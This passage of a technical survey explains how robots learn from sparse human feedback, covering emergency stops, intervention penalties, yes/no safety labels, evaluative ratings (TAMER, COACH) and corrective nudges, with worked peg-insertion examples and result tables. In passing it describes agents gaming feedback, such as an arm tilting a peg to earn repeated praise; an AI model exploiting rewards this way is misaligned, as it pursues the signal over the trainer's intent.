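On a different 1.3-kilometre stretch of pavement, the robot averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements. After additional training on the data from that run, it averaged 218.3 metres on the same stretch. The improvement may not carry over fully to new streets, because the robot had already practised on this one.

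### Ending the episode

An emergency stop can also shape learning by cutting off the agent's chance to earn more reward. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, start from the observation that a competent expert visits only a small part of the space of possible states. A robot crossing a room to reach a door has no need to explore the kitchen. If a supervisor ends the episode whenever the robot strays, it stops wasting time there. The algorithm is the simplest of the four:

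1. Run any reinforcement learning algorithm as usual.
2. When the agent leaves the set of permitted states, end the episode with no further reward.
3. Reset the agent to a starting state and continue.

Ending the episode early works as a punishment because rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so it can only reduce the total reward. If each step instead carried a small time penalty, as in some robot systems, stopping early could increase the total, and the designer would have to add an explicit penalty for being stopped.

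Ainsworth and colleagues also calculated what an overcautious supervisor costs. If the permitted set includes every state the expert ever visits, the best policy that stays inside it is at least as good as the expert. If the stops also exclude some states that the expert does visit, then

loss ≤ H × Σ h(s)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode, and the sum runs over the wrongly excluded states. In an episode of 240 steps, if these probabilities add up to 0.01, the loss is at most 2.4 out of a possible 240. Occasional false alarms in places the expert rarely goes are therefore cheap.

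In a small grid game with slippery ice, the researchers replaced half the states with stops, and standard algorithms learned much faster with only a slight loss in final performance. Ten expert runs were enough to decide where to put the stops. In a simulation of a running cheetah, many ordinary agents learned to flip onto their backs and scoot, while agents with stops did not. In all of these experiments, the researchers computed the permitted states from expert runs instead of having a person press a button, so the results show what consistent stops can do without testing stops from people.

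These stops do more to speed up learning than to provide protection, because the episode ends only after the agent has left the permitted set. On a real robot, somebody also has to perform a reset after each stop. A fixed set of permitted states also fails to catch an agent that lingers in them, such as a robot that never leaves its starting position, which the expert visited too. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest permitting different states at different times, or limiting how often the agent may visit each one.

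### Treating the intervention as a penalty

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, used the decision to intervene as the only reward. They argue that people often detect mistakes better than they correct them. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has shown the car a poor way to drive, but has correctly identified that something went wrong. The method works as follows:

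1. Run the policy while a person watches.
2. When the person intervenes, give the step just before the intervention a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
3. Add all the steps to the training data, including any that the person controlled, and train the policy to maximise its total reward.

The reinforcement learning algorithm estimates the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it, so the penalty gradually spreads back to earlier states. If the arm takes ten actions a second and the supervisor presses two seconds after the failure begins, the penalty arrives 20 steps late. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, its effect at the true onset is 0.99²⁰, or about 82% of its original size. In principle, the method can therefore discourage the error that led to the failure, but it also discourages every harmless action in between until the algorithm has trained on enough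 other episodes to distinguish those actions from the error.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in simulation with artificial supervisors of varying skill. The next table shows results for the weakest supervisor on each task. Scores for the hopping and walking robots are scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. Scores for the robot hand are success rates at rotating a pen.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed interventions | HG-DAgger |
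|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Pen rotation | about 10% | 64% | 28% | 29% |

RLIF far outperformed its supervisors, while HG-DAgger, which copies their actions, stayed closer to their level. The advantage was smaller with a strong supervisor, and on the walking task a version of HG-DAgger with frequent, randomly timed takeovers did slightly better than RLIF (113 against 109).

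These results warrant caution for two reasons. All the methods started with some expert demonstrations, so RLIF did not learn these skills from interventions alone. More importantly, the weak supervisors acted badly but judged actions very well, because they decided when to intervene using a separate estimate of each action's value that came from a much better policy. When the researchers based this estimate on progressively worse policies, the score on the walking task with the weakest supervisor fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34. RLIF therefore doesn't need supervisors who act well, but it still assumes they judge well. Its theoretical guarantee also depends on good judgement. The proven limit on RLIF's shortfall is no larger than DAgger's if the supervisor usually intervenes when the policy's action is worse than their own or a reference policy's by more than some margin.

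Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations, and the person used a 3D mouse to take control briefly at each intervention. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds and about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a success rate of 95%. These results are good evidence that the timing of takeovers can serve as a reward, but they don't show that a button could have replaced the mouse.

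### When people actually intervene

Later experiments cast doubt on the assumption of good judgement. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, between viewings of the same video. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A robot that takes ten actions a second would take 33 in that time, so a penalty on the single step before an intervention may fall far from the actual mistake.

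Their method keeps the −1 penalty but adds a reward of 10 for success, and it estimates the whole distribution of possible outcomes for each action rather than the average. For example, pushing a box towards its target may sometimes succeed and sometimes provoke an intervention, which an average would hide. The method compares the worse part of the distribution for several candidate actions and picks the action whose bad outcomes are mildest.

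In the simulated tests, people decided when to intervene and a trained policy supplied the corrective movements, so the human input was very close to a stop signal. (Some robot fleets divide the work similarly, with one person who only triggers takeovers.) On a box-arranging task, the method reached 94% success with no safety violations, well ahead of RLIF. It also exceeded 90% success on a real arm inserting a USB plug, while RLIF did poorly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that operators couldn't see the plug clearly and so intervened late or in the wrong place.

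Teegavarapu and colleagues observed that people tend to step in when progress stalls. This is a deeper problem for the penalty, which may then punish an action that was no worse than any other. In their test, four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks while six algorithms learned from the supervision, and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time. RLIF succeeded on Luo and colleagues' real robot arm, perhaps partly because their episodes lasted at most five seconds, which left little time between a mistake and the response to it.

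Teegavarapu and colleagues' own algorithm gives a bonus to the person's corrective actions instead of penalising the steps before them. To keep the bonus from spreading backwards and rewarding the behaviour that led to the intervention, it maintains two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and uses only the second to evaluate future states. A pre-trained two-armed robot using this method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for a method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also uses the corrective actions, and tries to identify the states in which imitating the person is better than relying on the learned values. Neither approach would work with a stop button, because both require a record of what the person did.

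Research on self-driving cars instead tries to work out why each stop happened. *DRARL* (2025) looks for unusual behaviour by other road users before a disengagement and treats the start of that behaviour as the start of the cause, for example when a pedestrian began to accelerate. It also filters out casual disengagements, which do not reflect a failure of the policy. In tests it correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames (92.5%) from casual disengagements. This approach keeps the human input to a single bit and recovers the missing context from the car's recordings, but it depends on the car having detected the relevant object.

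### A guarantee from yes/no safety labels

None of these methods can guarantee that a learning agent will never do anything unsafe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves that such a guarantee is possible under strong assumptions. Between episodes, its algorithm, SABRE, selects actions in states the agent has already visited for a person to label as safe or unsafe, so nobody has to watch the agent live.

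SABRE keeps track of every safety rule that fits the answers so far. Suppose the rule for the peg task is that pushing is safe below some angle of tilt, and the supervisor has said that pushing is safe at 1 degree and unsafe at 8. Any limit between 1 and 8 degrees is still possible, so the possible rules disagree about a push at 5 degrees. The algorithm then proceeds in a loop:

1. Allow only policies that are safe under every remaining rule.
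2. Among these, find one that is likely to reach states where the rules disagree about some action.
3. Run it without taking any of the disputed actions.
4. After the episodes, ask the person about the disputed actions, and discard the rules that conflict with the answers.

The arm might reach a tilt of 5 degrees and lift the peg instead of pushing, and a person would judge afterwards whether a push would have been safe. Once few reachable disagreements remain, SABRE searches for the policy with the highest task reward among those known to be safe.

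The theorem guarantees with certainty that the agent never takes an unsafe action during training and that the final policy is safe. With a probability the designer can choose, the final policy also comes within a chosen margin ε of the best safe policy. The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The tilt example gives a rough idea of why. A well-placed question halves the range of possible limits, so doubling the precision takes about one more answer.

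The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The true safety rule is among the candidates the designer supplied, and every answer is correct.
- The designer knows at least one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm is available that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward while using only the permitted policies.
- Two technical measures of complexity are finite. One describes how varied the states are that different policies reach, and the other how quickly labels settle disagreements between rules.

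The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If the real danger depends on force as well as tilt, but every candidate rule is based only on tilt, the agent may be confidently wrong. A single mistaken answer could also permanently eliminate the true rule, and the earlier sections showed that people regularly make such mistakes.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a toy problem with four actions and episodes of five steps. Over 7,000 episodes, it took no unsafe actions, requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, and eventually earned about as much reward as a standard algorithm that ignored safety. The test shows that the method works when its main safety assumptions hold, but the problem is far simpler than controlling a robot arm from camera images.

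### What limits a stop

A stop signal marks the robot's current behaviour as wrong but doesn't specify a better one. If exactly one of the 27 possible nudges is right and all are equally likely, ruling out a wrong one conveys about 0.05 bits, compared with 4.8 for identifying the right one. The timing of the press also indicates when the behaviour went wrong, but the agent still has to find a better action by trial and error. This is fairly easy in Pong, where "up" is always a safe answer. It is harder for a robot arm with a jammed peg, because most of the alternatives are also bad and each failed attempt requires another reset. Freezing can also be dangerous, for example for a car in fast traffic or a humanoid robot in mid-stride.

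Stop signals also arrive late. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by slowing the game down and letting the person inspect each action before it took effect. On a physical robot, as Korkmaz and Bıyık point out, conveying an action without carrying it out is difficult and slow, so the person has to guess what the robot will do next. They can press early and interrupt behaviour that would have been fine, or wait and risk pressing too late. Algorithms can partly correct the training data for reaction delay, but they can't undo damage that happened during the delay.

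Except in schemes like SABRE, where the person answers questions afterwards, someone has to watch the whole time, because the absence of a stop is informative only if someone was watching. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that constant monitoring is tedious and costly, and it produces fewer stops per hour as the robot improves. Their robot averaged about 0.8 metres per second while collecting data, with a disengagement every 11 seconds. At that speed, 218 metres between disengagements means four and a half minutes of watching for each press of the button. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person take breaks while the agent is in familiar, safe territory. That requires an algorithm that recognises every new kind of danger before the agent reaches it, because nobody would be there to stop the agent if the algorithm missed one.

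## Evaluative ratings given during or just after behaviour

A supervisor with a stop button can only object to what the arm does, but a second button for approval lets them also mark what it does well, such as lifting the peg off the rim before trying again. Ratings don't halt the arm, so they offer no protection at the time. Like stop signals, they are an appealing substitute for takeovers because people can often judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of piloting a helicopter, which takes an expert, though non-experts may still recognise good performance.

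Treating ratings as rewards for the agent to maximise is the obvious way to use them, but it can encourage unwanted behaviour. For example, an arm praised for straightening the peg could tilt it and straighten it again to earn more praise. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier studies often ran into such "positive reward cycles". Two other interpretations avoid this problem by treating a rating as a comment on the action.

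### Ratings as a prediction target

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that the supervisor has some level of approval H(s, a) for each action a in each state s. It learns an estimate Ĥ of this function by repeating three steps:

1. Take the action with the highest predicted rating in the current state.
2. If the supervisor gives a rating h, move the prediction towards it.
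3. If they give no rating, change nothing, because they may have stopped paying attention.

In its simplest form, the update in step 2 is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α · (h − Ĥ(s, a))

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. Knox and Stone calculated Ĥ from features of the situation, so each rating also changed the predictions for similar situations.

TAMER assumes that the supervisor's rating accounts for where an action leads, so it doesn't add up future ratings. For example, a supervisor might give a slight tilt a thumbs-down because a jam would follow two seconds later. Learning this way is fast, but the agent learns only about dangers the supervisor foresees.

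Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris and 19 train a simulated car to climb out of a valley. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the best of the other methods compared cleared five. Some of those methods eventually reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

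### Ratings as a comparison with the usual behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, one group saw a bad dog that walked through the green area, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route.

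In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The average rating for its first step was +9.8 among people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the "alright" dog, and −10.8 among those who had seen the good dog. The step was identical, so the ratings must have depended on how the dog had behaved earlier.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret a rating as an estimate of the advantage:

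A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of this quantity over the actions that the current policy might choose. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the policy's usual choice. Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is known as evaluative COACH to distinguish it from an unrelated algorithm with the same acronym that learns from nudges. It applies each rating f directly to the policy:

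θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, θ are the policy's adjustable parameters, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence has no effect. If the ratings equal the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning no small change would improve it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a version that also credits earlier actions. In practice, a supervisor doesn't know the policy's exact probabilities and has to judge its usual behaviour by watching it.

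### How the two readings diverge

Suppose the tilted peg is touching the rim and the arm can push, back off slightly, or lift and straighten the peg. The next table uses invented values. The early policy pushes 80% of the time and chooses each other action 10% of the time, for an average value of −0.7. The improved policy lifts 90% of the time and chooses each other action 5% of the time, for an average of 0.85. The supervisor's ratings equal the advantage.

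| Action | Value | Rating under the early policy | Rating under the improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −0.3 | −1.85 |
| Back off | 0 | +0.7 | −0.85 |
| Lift and straighten | +1 | +1.7 | +0.15 |

Raters praise the arm at first for backing off, because that is better than pushing, but criticise it later because by then it can do better. They praise lifting less as it becomes routine.

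Evaluative COACH handles both changes. A rating of +0.15 still makes lifting slightly more likely. TAMER, however, moves its prediction for lifting from 1.7 towards 0.15. With a step size of 0.5, two such ratings lower the prediction to 0.54. The prediction for backing off is still 0.7 because the arm has stopped trying it. The arm therefore switches to the worse action after the supervisor praised the better one, and the supervisor has to criticise backing off before the arm will lift again.

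MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave the robot a rapid burst of rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball. They also trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single, weaker reward for doing so, it drove forward. The robot learned all five behaviours they tried with evaluative COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three with TAMER. One of the researchers did the training, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method works with ordinary supervisors.

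Praise can also fade because supervisors get tired. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, report that people give fewer and less positive ratings over time, and list fatigue as a concern. An algorithm can't easily distinguish a tired supervisor from one who has stopped rating good behaviour because it has become normal.

The shifting standard is a particular problem for safety because a cost function must measure how dangerous an action is in absolute terms. A supervisor who has just watched the arm jam three pegs may praise it for merely scraping the rim, so a cost function fitted to ratings from early in training could treat scraping as acceptable. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reduces the problem by converting live scores into comparisons between moments within a short time window, when the supervisor's standard has had little time to change. This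 makes the ratings more consistent, but a comparison still doesn't establish that the better of two moments was safe.

### Delayed ratings

A rating typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action it refers to, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. A robot arm that takes ten actions a second takes another two to eight actions in that time. Working out which action the rating refers to is called credit assignment.

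TAMER spreads each rating over recent actions, crediting each action with the probability that the supervisor was reacting to it, given an assumed distribution of reaction times. If all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, six of the arm's actions each receive a sixth of the credit. Evaluative COACH instead assigns the rating to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, and can also credit older actions with a weight that fades with their age. On the wheeled robot, this weight halved about every half second for ordinary ratings. It faded much more slowly for a special +4 reward, so that the reward could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

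These corrections depend on the setting. A delay of 0.2 seconds worked for the wheeled robot, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts evaluative COACH to deep neural networks, used just over a second. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment with a deep-network version of TAMER in which small changes to the assumed delay greatly affected performance.

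In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) treat the delay as random and combine ratings with an ordinary task reward. Their algorithm learns two functions. Q estimates the long-run task reward, and H predicts the supervisor's ratings. When a rating arrives, the algorithm trains H to predict it for each of the recent steps it might refer to. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

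α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step. It falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and eventually approaches zero.

The researchers tested DQN-TAMER in a small maze and a simulated taxi game, using a program in place of the supervisor. The program's ratings referred to the current step 30% of the time, the previous step 60% of the time and the step before that 10% of the time. The learning algorithm treated all three as equally likely, because a designer wouldn't know the true distribution. In the maze, adding the ratings directly to the task reward sped up learning when there was no delay, but with a delay it was no better than ignoring them. DQN-TAMER learned faster than the alternatives with or without the delay. When the ratings stopped after 30 episodes, it continued to improve, while the version that relied on ratings alone stopped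 improving. In a demonstration with a real toy car, DQN-TAMER also learned to navigate a maze from a person's facial expressions, although the software misread about 15% of them.

Shrinking the weight on ratings over time makes sense when they are a temporary aid to learning a task whose reward is already correct. It works poorly for safety preferences that the task reward leaves out. If the reward covers only whether the peg goes in, the supervisor's low ratings for scraping the rim will gradually have less effect on how the arm moves.

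Correcting for reaction time also doesn't identify when the failure began. In the running example, the peg begins to tilt at second 13. If the supervisor presses thumbs-down at second 15.5, just after the peg touches the rim, a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press assigns the blame to actions between seconds 14.7 and 15.3, and none to the actions that caused the tilt. The supervisor could avoid this by rating the tilt as it happens, if they notice it, or by marking the moment on a recording afterwards.

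### How quickly people can judge

Spacing out the ratings makes each one easier to match to an action. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, measured how much time people need. They mainly wanted to replace button presses with brain signals, which they recorded from five people. For comparison, they asked online workers to watch an agent move through a maze and press one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. The agent moved at one of three speeds and made the correct move 80% of the time.

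| Seconds between moves | Correct moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly | Comfort, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74.1% | 53.4% | 5.4 |
| 1.0 | 69.8% | 52.6% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.4% | 21.6% | 3.9 |

The accuracy figures exclude people who labelled fewer than half of the moves. At the fastest speed, these people made up 43% of participants. Most of the online workers said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds or more between moves to label them all correctly.

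Even at the slowest speed, people caught only about half of the errors. If they marked as wrong every correct move that they failed to label correctly, only about a third of the moves they marked as wrong were errors. The share would be higher if they left some of those correct moves unlabelled. At the fastest speed, the average key press came 0.18 seconds after a correct move, which is less than the 0.2 seconds that Knox and Stone consider the minimum for a human response. Many of these presses were probably late reactions to the previous move, in which case the agent would have received credit or blame for the wrong action.

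If each judgement takes 1.5 to 3 seconds, a supervisor could give 8 to 16 ratings during a 24-second run with the peg, so each rating would have to cover 15 to 30 of the arm's 240 actions. Judging a robot arm's actions is probably harder than judging a move in a maze, which would make the ratings even sparser.

### One label for a whole segment

How much is lost when one thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers many actions? Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyse this mathematically. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments, and a supervisor gives each segment one label. The probability of a thumbs-up depends on R, the total reward in the segment:

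P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))

This function is steep near R = 0 and almost flat when R is large. Suppose a peg run has ten segments, each with a reward of 1, and a scrape reduces one segment's reward to 0. The total reward falls from 10 to 9. If the supervisor gives the whole run a single label, the chance of a thumbs-up falls only from 99.995% to 99.988%, so they would approve of the run almost every time with or without the scrape. If they label each segment instead, the chance for the segment with the scrape falls from 73% to 50%, which is much easier to detect.

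Du and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward that the agent misses out on compared with the best policy. Their upper limit on regret contains the factor

exp(H · r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. In their experiments, H was 100 and r_max was 0.5. The factor is then about 72 billion for one label per episode and about 12 for ten labels. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid nearly the same exponential growth in the hardest cases. If the supervisor instead reports each segment's total reward as a number, with some noise, dividing the episode more finely barely helps, because the number doesn't saturate as the thumb does.

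The simulations agreed with the theory, but they generated the labels from the formula, which people may not follow. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded segments of simulated movement and often gave different ratings to segments with similar rewards. If people compare a run with the agent's usual performance, as they did with the virtual dog, an otherwise excellent run could still get a thumbs-down for one scrape. The theory applies best to a supervisor who approves of any run in which the peg goes in. A single label from that supervisor at the end of a run would not show the minor contacts that a safety engineer wants to find.

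### Combining ratings with corrections

Like a stop signal, a thumbs-down leaves the arm to discover a better action for itself. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) fill this gap by letting the supervisor both rate and correct. Their method, CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), starts from ten demonstrations and then gives every step a weight q:

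- q = 1 by default, while the robot is doing well.
- q = 0 after the supervisor presses a button to mark the behaviour as bad, until they press it again.
- q = α while the supervisor corrects the movement with a remote controller. Here α is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones.

If the supervisor corrects 20% of the steps, α is 80/20 = 4, so each corrected step counts four times as much as an uncorrected one. The policy then minimises

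−q · log π(a | s)

for the actions that the robot carried out, including any corrections. This amounts to imitating good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour. Ratings decide which parts of the robot's own experience it should imitate, and corrections supply actions that it would not have tried. When the peg jams and the supervisor can't see how to free it, they can set the weight to 0 and keep the failed attempts out of the training data.

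Ten people tested the method and several alternatives on four simulated tasks: closing a microwave, pushing a button, lifting the lid off a saucepan and unplugging a charger. Three people trained the robot for each combination of task and method. The next table gives the average success rate across the tasks.

| Method | What it adds to the ten demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nothing | 38% |
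| Ratings only | The robot's actions that the person rated as good | 49% |
| HG-DAgger | Corrections | 74% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Corrections and all of the robot's other actions | 87% |
| CEILing | Corrections and the robot's other actions that the person rated as good | 94% |

Intervention Weighted Regression and CEILing differ mainly in whether the supervisor can discard bad behaviour, so the ratings appear to have added about seven percentage points. Corrections added far more. With ratings alone, the robot could only repeat what it already did, and Chisari and colleagues suspect that imprecisely timed presses let some bad actions into the data. This result is weaker evidence against TAMER and evaluative COACH, which learn from negative ratings as well as positive ones. On a real robot arm, CEILing achieved success rates of 83 to 95% on four tasks after about an hour of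 training or less, with corrections during 16 to 24% of the steps.

A weight of 0 removes an action from the training data without discouraging it. The policy may still push a jammed peg if it has learned to push in similar situations, so CEILing's ratings can't replace a penalty or a separate cost function for dangerous actions.

### Prompted and voluntary ratings

None of these methods specifies whether the system or the supervisor decides when to give a rating. A system that asks for ratings at regular intervals will collect more of them, and Koppol and colleagues found that a thumbs rating takes little effort. But when supervisors rate only when they see a reason to, their timing also conveys information. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a virtual-reality experiment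 at the German Aerospace Center.

Participants stood at a workstation in a simulated workshop and sorted objects from crates by colour. A humanoid robot brought them new crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. It stopped automatically if it came within a metre of anyone. Participants rated its behaviour in a pop-up panel by answering the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

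In the voluntary group, 23 people could open the panel whenever they wanted. In the prompted group, 21 people saw it after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. The session lasted up to 15 minutes. Afterwards, participants answered questionnaires about how safe they had felt, how much mental effort the session took and how much control they had.

| | Prompted | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
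| Average ratings per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

The researchers found no credible difference between the groups in mental effort or time spent per rating. Prompts produced 76% more ratings, but the additional ratings were mostly positive. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 negative ratings per person in the prompted group and 1.2 in the voluntary group. By the entropy formula, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can convey at most 0.37 bits when 93% of ratings are positive, as in the prompted group, and 0.76 bits when 78% are, as in the voluntary group. The maximum per person is therefore about 3.4 bits for prompted ratings and 4.0 for voluntary ones, even though the prompted group gave more ratings.

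Voluntary ratings also matched people's sense of safety more closely than prompted ratings did. In the statistical model, a one-unit increase in the perceived-safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 in the voluntary group and by 1.07 in the prompted group. The ratio between these effects is about 2.7, but its size is very uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.7.

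Evidence about physical danger was weaker. The researchers calculated how close the robot came to a collision in the five seconds before each rating, and they suggest that voluntary ratings were more sensitive to such threats to the participant. However, the interval for this difference includes zero, and the estimates, if anything, point the other way. Greater threat was associated with slightly fewer thumbs-up ratings in the prompted group and slightly more in the voluntary group.

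Coroiu and colleagues identify two features of the design that may have made the prompted ratings too positive. The panel appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. The wording may also have discouraged criticism, because the automatic stop prevented every collision and so the distance was always technically "sufficient". Prompting at a random moment, or asking whether the robot felt too close, might have reduced this bias. The researchers also recruited participants from their own institute. Nobody trained a policy on the ratings, so it is unknown whether voluntary ratings would have produced a safer robot.

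The comparison may make voluntary ratings look better than they are. Of the 48 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded four who gave no ratings. All four were probably in the voluntary group, since the other group received prompts. If so, about 15% of the voluntary group gave no ratings.

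## Brief corrective nudges

A nudge gives the arm a direction in which to search for a better action, which a thumbs-down does not. If the arm is pressing down on a jammed peg, the supervisor taps "up", and the policy stays in control but presses less or starts to lift. The supervisor only needs to know whether the current speed is too high or too low, not what it should be.

### Corrective COACH

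Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's corrective COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) suits agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as speeds. For each dimension of the action, the person signals h = +1 (increase), −1 (decrease) or 0 (no correction). As Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, the algorithm turns this signal into an error:

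error = h · e

Here e is an error size the designer chooses in advance. In versions that use neural networks, the policy learns to output the action it took plus the error. That label is only supposed to improve on the action taken, whereas the expert's label in DAgger is supposed to be the best action.

Suppose the arm is pressing the peg down at 2 millimetres per second (a vertical velocity of −2), and the best response is to lift at +6. The table assumes that the policy moves all the way to each new label and that the supervisor always nudges in the correct direction.

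| Error size e | Speed after each nudge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, … | Reaches +6 after 16 nudges |
| 4 | +2, +6 | Reaches +6 after two nudges |
| 20 | +18, −2, +18, −2, … | Never settles |

With the smallest error size, the supervisor needs four nudges just to stop the arm pressing on the rim. With the largest, the arm jerks the peg up at three times the right speed, and the next correction sends the peg back into the rim.

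The original algorithm reduces this problem with a second model, H, which predicts the supervisor's nudges from their earlier ones. After each nudge, H moves part of the way towards h, and the algorithm multiplies the error e by the size of H. The steps therefore get larger when successive nudges agree and smaller when the direction changes. Suppose e is 8, H starts at 0, and H moves halfway each time. The first "up" raises H to 0.5, so the speed changes by 4, from −2 to +2. The second raises H to 0.75, so the speed changes by 6, to +8. This is too fast, so the supervisor taps "down". H falls to −0.125, and the speed drops by only 1, to +7.

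The deep version, D-COACH, uses a neural network as the policy. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, replaced H with a memory of past corrections. The network retrains on this memory after every nudge and at regular intervals. With a simulated teacher, a network with the memory learned more from advice that was wrong 20% of the time than a network without it learned from perfect advice. In a car-racing game, a policy that an experienced teacher trained for about 75 minutes averaged 903 points, and 900 counts as solving the game.

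In the 2019 study, ten people used arrow keys to teach two driving tasks in 20-minute sessions. The earlier version needed recorded demonstrations before the nudging could begin. Removing that step cut people's total teaching time by about 45% on one task and more than 80% on the other. An experienced teacher also trained a small real robot car to drive in six minutes.

Nudges stored in the memory go out of date. In the example with e = 4, the first nudge stores +2 as the label for a jammed peg. Once the policy has learned to lift at +6, retraining on that label pulls it back towards +2. D-COACH limits this effect by discarding its oldest corrections, but this also wastes human effort.

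### Nudges as sets of acceptable actions

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, avoid the conflict by interpreting a nudge as indicating a set of acceptable actions. In the simplest form of their method, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), the set contains every action closer to the corrected action than to the robot's own.

When the arm moves at −2 and an "up" nudge suggests +2, the acceptable speeds are those above 0. A second "up" at +2, suggesting +6, narrows them to speeds above 4. If the arm later tries +10, a "down" suggesting +6 also rules out speeds above 8. The right speed is in the remaining range of 4 to 8, and the first nudge is still valid.

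When an action has several dimensions, this rule accepts about half of all possible actions, which isn't very informative. CLIC therefore narrows the set to a cone around the direction of the nudge. The designer chooses the cone's opening angle based on how accurate they expect the person to be. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut, success fell when the angle exceeded 120 degrees, because the cone included too many bad actions. When the nudges were 45 degrees off, success fell at angles below 90 degrees, because the cone could exclude the right action.

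To train the policy, CLIC constructs a target distribution:

target(a) ∝ P(a is in the set) · π(a | s)

The first factor falls smoothly from 1 to 0 across the edge of the set, which allows for imprecise nudges. The second is the current policy, so the target favours acceptable actions that are already likely under that policy. This keeps each update small. A version that treated all acceptable actions equally performed much worse.

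Li and colleagues compared CLIC with D-COACH on four simulated tasks. They tested CLIC with a simple policy like D-COACH's and with a flexible one that can represent several good actions for the same state.

| Task | CLIC, flexible policy | CLIC, simple policy | D-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 85.3% | 73.3% | 52.0% |
| Fitting a square nut | 94.0% | 6.5% | 24.3% |
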